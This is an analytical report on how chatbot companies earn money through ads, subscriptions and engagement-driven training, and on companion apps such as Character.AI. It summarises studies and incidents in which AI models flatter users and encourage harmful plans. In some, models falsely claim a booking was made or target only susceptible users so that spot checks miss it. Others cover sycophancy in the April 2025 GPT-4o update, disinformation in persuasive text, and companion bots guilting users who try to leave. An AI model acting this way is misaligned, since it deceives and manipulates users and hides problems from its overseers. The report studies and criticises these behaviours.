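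Two of the model's assumptions may make ads look better than they are. The first is that people know how much ads reduce the quality of their service and pay less accordingly, but most participants in the book experiment didn't notice the chatbot steering them. If people can't see the damage, fewer of them leave when the company runs more ads. The second assumption is that subscriptions alone must pay for a service without ads, but ChatGPT served free users for more than three years before it had ads, because investors covered the cost. That assumption would be more realistic in a bust, when investors might no longer do so.

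Competition could change the results in either direction. The model has only one company, whereas a ChatGPT user who dislikes ads can switch to another chatbot.

### The dispute over ads

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who worked on OpenAI's models, resigned as the ad test began and explained why in a New York Times essay. She worried that a business built on ads would give the company a growing reason to override its own rules, as she believes Facebook did, though she didn't claim that ads are immoral and expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. She argued that people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent a company from using such material to manipulate them. She suggested alternatives such as charging businesses more to subsidize free users and giving an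 independent body real power over how the company uses the data.

The ads have since changed in roughly the way she feared, but not by much. The label is harder to see and advertisers have more ways to target people, but OpenAI still keeps ads out of the answers.

Shortly before the launch, Anthropic took the opposite position and pledged to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placement. It argued that even ads beside an answer would give it a reason to favor conversations that end in a purchase. If a user complains of poor sleep, for instance, a company that depends on ads has a reason to steer the conversation toward a product instead of the cause. The pledge costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Anthropic also left itself room to reconsider, promising only to explain its reasons if it did. Altman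 replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people. That is unfair, since Claude has a free plan, but people who can't afford a subscription would lose out if every company made the same pledge.

Perplexity, an AI search company, tried ads before OpenAI did. It introduced sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 and later phased them out, and its executives explained that users must be able to trust that an answer is the best available. This suggests that a young company that needs revenue may decide trust is worth more than ads, but the evidence is limited because Perplexity had far fewer users than OpenAI and so gave up much less revenue.

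Ji and colleagues report that in 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot ads aimed at minors. OpenAI already says it doesn't show ads to users it believes to be under 18. The bill would make that policy harder to abandon when money is short, but it wouldn't protect adults, who make up the current market.

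### Need or opportunity?

OpenAI said at the launch that ads help pay for the infrastructure behind its cheaper plans. Search Engine Land reported in January that the company had infrastructure commitments of more than $1.4 trillion and an annual revenue run rate of only $20 billion. But ads were not yet a "last resort", if that meant OpenAI had no other way to fund itself. It launched them during a boom, when investors were still eager to back it. It had also postponed its work on ads in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had badly needed the revenue.

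Other companies' choices suggest that OpenAI would have turned to ads even if it hadn't been short of money. Microsoft sells ads in its Copilot chatbot and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads, and both had large profits when they started. Anthropic needed outside capital as much as OpenAI did but promised to do without ads. As with the companies that survived the dot-com bust, a company's existing business is a better predictor of whether it turns to ads than a shortage of money. OpenAI has over a billion users who pay nothing, and ads are the obvious way to earn money from them.

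Scarcer capital may matter more for what OpenAI does next. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told employees in early December 2026 that revenue would replace weekly users as its most important measure. Revenue was below target, and OpenAI planned to go public in 2027. Brockman also told employees to resist pressures that get in the way of the mission. The new measure could weaken one incentive to chase engagement, since OpenAI would have less reason to attract people who bring in no money. But it gives managers a stronger reason to earn more from each free user, although the January principles say that trust comes before revenue. This pressure can't explain the less visible ad label, because OpenAI introduced it by October, before the reports that its revenue had stalled.

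## What happens when a model is trained to hold attention?

A company can train its chatbot to get people to use it more. Chai, which runs an app for chatting with artificial characters, published a working method for this in 2023. In later experiments, models trained to please people also learned to flatter them and sometimes to deceive them. OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT carried no ads then, and OpenAI had just raised a great deal of money, so neither advertising nor a shortage of capital explains the episode.

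### From logged behavior to chosen replies

The method resembles the ranking of a social media feed, but the software scores possible replies instead of posts. It has four steps:

1. The company logs signals such as ratings, whether the user wrote back, whether they asked for a different reply and whether they returned the next day.
2. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those signals from the conversation so far and a proposed reply.
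3. It uses the reward model's scores to improve the chatbot. It can generate several replies and send only the one with the highest score, or it can train the chatbot itself to write replies that score well.
4. It gives the new version to some users and the old version to others, and keeps whichever does better. The new conversations then provide data for another round.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai did this. Their chatbot was small even for its time, and they had trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it dull. For each message, it wrote four replies and the reward model picked one. The researchers tried three reward models, each predicting something different, on separate groups of new users for 30 days. They compared each group with users whose chatbot had no reward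 model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 of every 100 new users would normally have been active on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to 13. The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 percentage points.

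Avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention about twice as much as trying to get users to send another message. So keeping people in a conversation and getting them to come back are partly separate goals, and a company will choose between them based on how it earns money.

Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. More data helped most. Ten times as many logged conversations added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, compared with 5 points for a reward model ten times larger. That favors companies that already have a huge number of users.

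The paper is an unfinished company preprint, with an "X" in place of some of the numbers. Irvine and colleagues claim in the abstract that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a better chatbot. Even so, tests on thousands of real users are good evidence that the method works. The researchers assumed that people who stay longer and return more often are enjoying themselves, and did not measure whether the method made anyone better off.

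### Why longer sessions can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with that assumption using a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from watching him eat whether refilling the bowl would give him more of something he enjoys or make it harder for him to stop.

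Their mathematical model divides a person into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a considered self, which decides whether to visit at all. They wrote it for social media feeds, but it also fits a chatbot if each reply can tempt the user to send another message. The considered self's expected net benefit from a session is

(*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

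and the expected length of the session, in replies, is

1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *v* is the average value of a reply to the considered self, and *W* is the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing. After each reply, *q* is the chance that she still has a good reason to continue, and *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", is the chance that the reply tempts her to continue regardless. The first part of each formula covers the time she wanted to spend, and the second part covers the time she spends after she would rather have left. If the net benefit is negative, she doesn't visit.

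Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.4. The company can then make its chatbot more tempting or more useful:

| Version of the chatbot | *p* | *q* | Replies per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.0 |
| More tempting | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.0 |
| As tempting as she will tolerate | 0.67 | 0.80 | 7 | 0 |
| More tempting still | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| More useful | 0 | 0.86 | 7 | 2.8 |

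A company that sees only session length can't distinguish the useful version from the one that gives her no benefit, because she reads seven replies either way. If the company can change only temptation, engagement peaks when her benefit reaches zero. The company's data shows steady improvement until then, but slightly more temptation makes her quit altogether.

The company in this model wants to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that what they do shows what they want. A nonprofit with the same data could make the same mistake, so more funding alone would not prevent it.

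In this model, return visits are a better guide to a product's value to its users than minutes spent, because the considered self decides whether to come back. But they show only that a visit seems worth something, not how much. The model also assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will turn out. Someone who always expects to chat for ten minutes but stays for an hour may keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

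### Learning to please simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns if its developer rewards it for users' approval. They started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other AI models played the users, partly because running such an experiment on real people would be unethical. There were four settings:

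- Users of a therapy chatbot said they wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
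- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme ones.

Harmful behavior appeared after a few rounds of training. Every simulated user in these first tests rewarded it, which is unrealistic, so the researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognize those users from background information about them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would probably see few problems.

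The obvious safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in standard safety data barely changed the therapy model's behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often worked better. But in the booking setting, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about bookings and instead steered people away from making them, which is harder to detect.

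These results show what can happen when feedback rewards bad behavior, not how often real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues found the same tendency in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but these were also much weaker than the models companies sell now.

To study competition for an audience, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality, chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions, and in a second method also trained them to predict what the audience thought of each version. The researchers then tested the trained models against the originals on new material and had another AI model check the texts for false claims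 and other problems.

The second method gave these results:

| Task and problem | Model | Share of contests won against the original | Texts with the problem, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
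| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The abstract makes these results sound more dramatic. The 188.6% increase in disinformation it reports for social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales and elections, it pairs a gain from one training run with a harm from another. For example, Llama's best sales result came with 5.7% more misrepresentation, not the 14% in the abstract.

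Still, the problems that El and Zou looked for became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. It is also unclear whether dishonesty caused the models' success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, so some of the dishonesty may be a by-product of the training. In the one case El and Zou checked with real people, the simulated audience was a fair guide, as participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

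### People prefer advice that takes their side

Real people also reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among replies that took a clear position, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the top comment said they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. Reddit commenters aren't always right, but models that side with the poster this often are probably too lenient.

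In three experiments with 2,405 people, some participants got replies that took their side in a personal dispute and others got replies that said they were wrong:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with friendly or neutral wording | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +43% | −21% |
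| Real dispute from their own life, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), has the same title but includes only the first and last experiments. The experiment added in 2026 largely repeats the first with new participants and finds a somewhat smaller effect. It made no difference whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human, so telling users they are talking to a machine is unlikely to protect them.

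In the live chat, people also rated the flattering model's replies 9% higher than the other model's and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. But the researchers had told the other model to treat the participant's behavior as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so a balanced model might have been as popular as the flattering one. The researchers also asked about future use after only one conversation and did not measure whether people came back.

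Flattery is a harder problem than the one Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Their party guest knows on reflection that he has eaten too many chips, so a company could learn this by asking him later. But people who got flattering advice thought it was good, and many described it as objective, so a company that trained a model on their ratings would get more flattery.

Cheng and colleagues finished testing the 11 models in August 2025, so their figures don't cover the models on sale in late 2026. The results of the human experiments are more likely to still hold, since people's liking for agreement is unlikely to have changed.

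### Heavy use and loneliness

Whether heavy chatbot use harms people over time is less clear. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Four of the 11 researchers worked at OpenAI.

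People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier after four weeks, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had felt at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

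The researchers did assign the chatbot's manner at random, and those results are more reassuring. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. For a given amount of time, those with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those using text. Adjusting for time may hide some harm, because an engaging voice could make people dependent by getting them to talk longer. But the study gives no clear sign that a warmer manner is harmful in itself, at least for people who use a chatbot for a few minutes a day.

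### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it from time to time without changing its name. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, counted five major updates. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model far more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

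OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, at the same time, changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. The company later said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Williams and colleagues had warned about much the same training signal five months earlier.

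The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those the company used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new model. Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some expert testers thought it seemed "slightly off", but OpenAI trusted the user data and released it anyway. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest why that was a mistake. If people prefer a flattering model, a trial that measures what they prefer will favor it.

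Users began mocking the model's flattery online within hours. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Altman admitted that "we missed the mark", according to the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give more weight to its expert testers. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), it also said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, as it does with other safety risks.

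OpenAI caught the problem quickly because the flattery was crude. An update that made the model slightly more agreeable would have done just as well in the user trial and might have drawn no complaints.

### Usage targets

In November 2025 the New York Times journalists Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported that usage had influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company had compared several candidate versions, and people who used the one it chose were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Staff who specialized in the model's behavior had warned that this version was too eager to keep conversations going. If this account is right, OpenAI had completed all four steps of Chai's method, with daily return as the measure of success.

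The timing of the update fits poorly with the argument that revenue pressure was behind it. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion on March 31, less than four weeks before the update. The company was trying to grow, but it had no immediate need for the money that extra users might bring in.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, but did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. This makes its later promise not to optimize for time spent weaker than it sounds. Chai's second reward model, for example, barely lengthened conversations but increased the number of people who came back by a quarter.

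OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August, gave sycophantic replies in fewer than 6% of cases in a test designed to provoke them, down from 14.5% for GPT-4o. But many users found the new model cold, and OpenAI made it warmer within about a week. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that competition was the strongest the company had ever faced. He set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

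The Wall Street Journal reported in December that Altman's "code red", which postponed OpenAI's work on ads, also called for better use of "user signals" to improve ChatGPT. These signals can be useful, since a thumbs-down often means the answer was wrong. But the order shows OpenAI was willing to rely more on the kind of data that had contributed to the April failure, and it cited competition from Google as the reason.

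### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence and that the chatbot discouraged their son from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied in court in November that his death resulted from misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. The company also said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

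Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the April 25 update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. His parents' case is about the earlier version of GPT-4o, which had been available for almost a year and which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the update. If they are right, withdrawing the update removed only the most obvious part of the problem.

Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November. Four concern suicides, and three concern people who say that ChatGPT caused delusions or other mental health crises. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoia. Adams had no part in his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and direct people to real-world support. It had introduced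 parental controls in September.

These are allegations, and it is very hard to establish why someone died by suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. That is about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users, many of whom would have been in crisis even if they had never used a chatbot.

OpenAI did concede in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A model that encourages people to keep talking therefore exposes more of them to less reliable safeguards, even if nobody intended that. The lawsuits may reveal more than outside researchers can, because courts can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and test results. These might show whether managers knew of a conflict between safety and usage and how they resolved it.

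### Subscriptions and the cost of heavy use

ChatGPT's consumer revenue came mainly from subscriptions when OpenAI released the flattering update, so charging users doesn't remove the incentive to please them. With a flat fee, though, the company earns more when users stay subscribed longer, not when they send more messages.

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs the company $8 in computing, and that 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 10 months and brings in $120 after computing costs. The company then trains its chatbot to be more appealing, and cancellations fall to 8% a month, so the average stay rises to 12.5 months:

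| Effect on use | Monthly computing cost | Total per subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $8 | $120 |
| No change in use | $8 | $150 |
| Use rises by 30% | $10.40 | $120 |
| Use rises by 50% | $12 | $100 |

In this example, a more appealing chatbot pays for itself only if it raises use by less than 30%. The ideal subscriber feels she can't do without the chatbot but doesn't talk to it much. Chai's second reward model produced roughly that pattern, as many more people returned but conversations were hardly longer.

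Heavy use costs AI companies money. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. Anthropic introduced weekly limits that August after some subscribers ran its coding tool around the clock. This expense gives companies a reason to avoid the endless conversations that critics fear, but they usually respond by capping messages, which doesn't make the chatbot less flattering.

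Subscribers can also demand a sycophantic model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave the old model back to people who paid. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Those users were too few to matter much to OpenAI's revenue, but a smaller company whose customers mostly want companionship would find it far harder to disappoint them.

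Ads reward longer conversations more directly. At ChatGPT's price of $25 per 1,000 showings, each ad brings in 2.5 cents. If a reply costs half a cent to generate, the company has to show more than one ad for every five replies before extra conversation is profitable. Investors' money has paid for a great deal of unprofitable use, and a company that could no longer afford it in a bust would have a reason to limit free users who see few ads. Cheaper computing would weaken that reason, since each reply would need less advertising to pay for it.

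## How have companion-AI companies tried to survive?

Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, runs the best-known companion service. Its 12 million monthly users spend an average of two hours a day there, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). The company still filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Companion companies are a useful test of the argument about revenue pressure because several ran short of money while selling a product that can exploit lonely people. Character.AI turned to ads and new charges, but lawsuits and regulators seem to have changed how companies treated users more than a lack of money did.

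### What a user costs and brings in

Most companion-app users pay nothing, although every conversation adds to computing costs, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. The apps make money from subscriptions, ads and in-app purchases.

Character.AI's bankruptcy disclosures make it possible to compare the two. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026 and took in $5.3 million in August, its best month, according to Reuters figures in Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. Pay and benefits cost another $19.7 million over the same eight months, Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment* reports. The table assumes that the company had 12 million users throughout and spread its costs evenly:

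| | Per month | Per user per month |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, August 2026 | $5.3 million | $0.44 |
| Computing, eight-month average | $7.0 million | $0.58 |
| Pay and benefits, eight-month average | $2.5 million | $0.21 |
| Shortfall | $4.2 million | $0.35 |

The company was actually losing about twice as much, $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Revenue was lower in other months, and the table omits legal fees and other overheads.

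Conversation itself was cheap to provide. If every user spent two hours a day with the service, each hour cost the company about one cent in computing but brought in only about 0.7 cents. A subscription cost $9.99 a month in August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. That was enough to cover the computing for 17 average users. Even if all the revenue a year later had come from subscriptions at that price, only 4.4% of users would have been paying.

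Replika, an older app that gives each user a single companion, charges sooner. Voice calls, role-play and relationship modes require a subscription. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates in *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* that Replika had about 2 million users and annual revenue of $24 million to $30 million. That is $1.00 to $1.25 per user per month, more than twice Character.AI's best figure. Charging sooner brings in more money per user, but it makes Replika depend on a small group of customers, probably including those most attached to their companions.

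### What Character.AI did as money ran short

Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. In 2024 Google hired them back and licensed the company's technology for about $2.7 billion, according to HWSW's *Megállapodott a Character.AI a pereskedő családokkal*. Much of that money went to Character.AI's investors. The remaining business stopped developing its own models and switched to freely available ones from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek. PYMNTS reports that by August 2025 Character.AI was looking for a buyer or a few hundred million dollars of new funding.

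Character.ai was already selling ads when it added in-app purchases in early 2026. Around the same time, it cut staff and used simpler models for some conversations. Users complained of more ads and tighter limits. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, calls the product "enshittified", slang for a service its owner has made worse to earn more from it.

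These measures helped, but in August 2026 computing still cost the company more than it earned. In July 2025 it had annualized revenue of about $30 million and roughly 20 million monthly users, or 12.5 cents per user per month. Thirteen months later it earned three and a half times as much from each user. It had also halved the computing cost of each token (a word or piece of a word), according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*.

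The events above closely fit the pressure argument. But in November 2025, Character.AI also stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step it called "more conservative than our peers" in a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. This took away some users' favorite activity and risked losing them while the company was short of money.

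Lawsuits are the most likely reason. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of these cases in early 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, and Pennsylvania sued it in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

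The danger to children seems to have come before the shortage of money. Employees were worried about how the products affected children before the Google deal, according to The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning*. The company was then one of the most sought-after startups in AI.

Neglecting safety was also expensive. Character.AI blamed its cash shortage on high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits must have made it harder to find investors, although a bankrupt company has an obvious reason to blame outsiders, and the computing bill alone exceeded revenue.

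On December 2, Character.AI announced that it had chosen buyers. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app and business, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney would pay $20 million to license some of the technology. A judge still had to approve both deals at a hearing due to begin on December 7. Business Today reports that Disney also plans to pay 66 Character.AI employees a total of $60 million a year, which is more than the $44.7 million the two deals would bring in.

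### How other companion firms responded

Replika's owner, Luka, faced conflicting pressure from a regulator and its paying customers. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Within days Luka removed erotic role-play, which had been part of the paid plan. Subscribers protested, and in late March Luka restored it, but only for people who had joined before February. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million.

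Inflection had much more money, raising $1.3 billion in 2023 to develop Pi, a chatbot meant to be kind and supportive, but it had no established way of earning money from Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff, including two of the founders, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. The remaining company turned to business customers. Like Character.AI's founders, Inflection's leaders could move to a richer company, so they had less need to maximize revenue from users.

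Some smaller companies closed. Embodied, which made an $800 robot companion for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was shutting down because an investor had withdrawn from a funding round. New Computer closed its companion app, Dot, in October 2025. Its two founders said their visions had diverged, so lack of money may not have been the cause.

At the other extreme is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime character whose hidden instructions, according to press reports, were to be possessive and extremely jealous. Users could raise an affection score to unlock more sexual behavior. The company was spending heavily and wanted subscribers, but investors were still giving it billions of dollars. It now belongs to SpaceX, which can also raise money easily. A company can evidently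 sell a companion designed to hold on to its users without the pressure of a bust.

### How the apps respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the best evidence on manipulative design. It reports that many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app, especially after a long conversation, so the company knows when a user is about to leave.

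The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at a secret. The two agreed almost every time.

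| App | Manipulative replies | Showed ads at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The first five averaged 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit.

The figures don't show that anyone at these companies planned the replies. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI offer huge numbers of characters, many of them written by users, and a jealous boyfriend character may cling to people because his author wanted him to. A model could also learn such replies from fiction or from training on user behavior. But the companies could test for them as easily as the researchers did, and Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave.

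To find out whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. It answered either politely or with one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

| The chatbot's answer to a goodbye | Time spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to quit (0–100) |
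|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five messages kept people longer than the neutral one. The researchers' claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14×" must refer to the number of messages, since time rose about sixfold at most. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and many were just being polite. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. In a sample of those who replied, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

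The most effective message, the hint about one more thing, also caused the least resentment. People who read it were no more likely to want to quit than those who read a neutral farewell, though they recognized it as somewhat manipulative. Customers may therefore punish a company for crude manipulation but tolerate a subtler kind. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a close relationship.

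The evidence on resentment is weaker than the evidence on continued use, because people rated an imaginary exchange with an app they had never used, and nobody tracked whether real users left. The extra minute and a half of use earns a company almost nothing unless it makes people more likely to subscribe or return, and the experiments measured neither.

### Funding or product type?

Across these companies, the type of product seems to predict manipulation better than weak funding does. Talkie had one of the highest rates, although its owner, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps sold mainly for entertainment or companionship, even though it has raised little from investors, depends on ads and has trained its chatbots to bring users back. Character.AI's rate was measured before it started showing ads. De Freitas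 and colleagues used messages from their audit in an experiment on May 24, 2025, and Character.AI introduced ads around the middle of that year.

The evidence that product type explains the differences is still weak. It comes largely from Flourish, the only wellness app in the audit, and rates vary greatly among the other five. Flourish also has a different legal form and offered no paid extras at the time, and either could explain its result. Ads don't explain the differences among the other five, since apps with ads had both the highest and the lowest rates.

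A better test would repeat the audit on the same apps after their finances had changed. If Character.AI's chatbots more often tried to keep users from leaving in September 2026 than in early 2025, that would support the argument that financial pressure makes chatbots more manipulative. Without such a test, the company's history shows only that a shortage of money led it to add ads and charges.

### Benefits and harms

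De Freitas and other colleagues found in earlier work that talking to a companion can reduce loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In one of their studies, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. That is a good test of a short daily chat, but it gives little evidence about how companions affect someone who uses one for two hours a day for years.

Most of the new evidence of harm in 2026 comes from legal disputes. The Kentucky Attorney General accuses Character.AI of encouraging suicide, isolation and psychological manipulation. Infobae reports that in November a coalition of states told the bankruptcy court that users' chats include disclosures of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. This shows that vulnerable people confide in the chatbots, but not that the chatbots worsened their condition. Courts have not ruled on that question, and the families'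 cases won't produce a ruling because the families reached agreements with Character.AI and Google.

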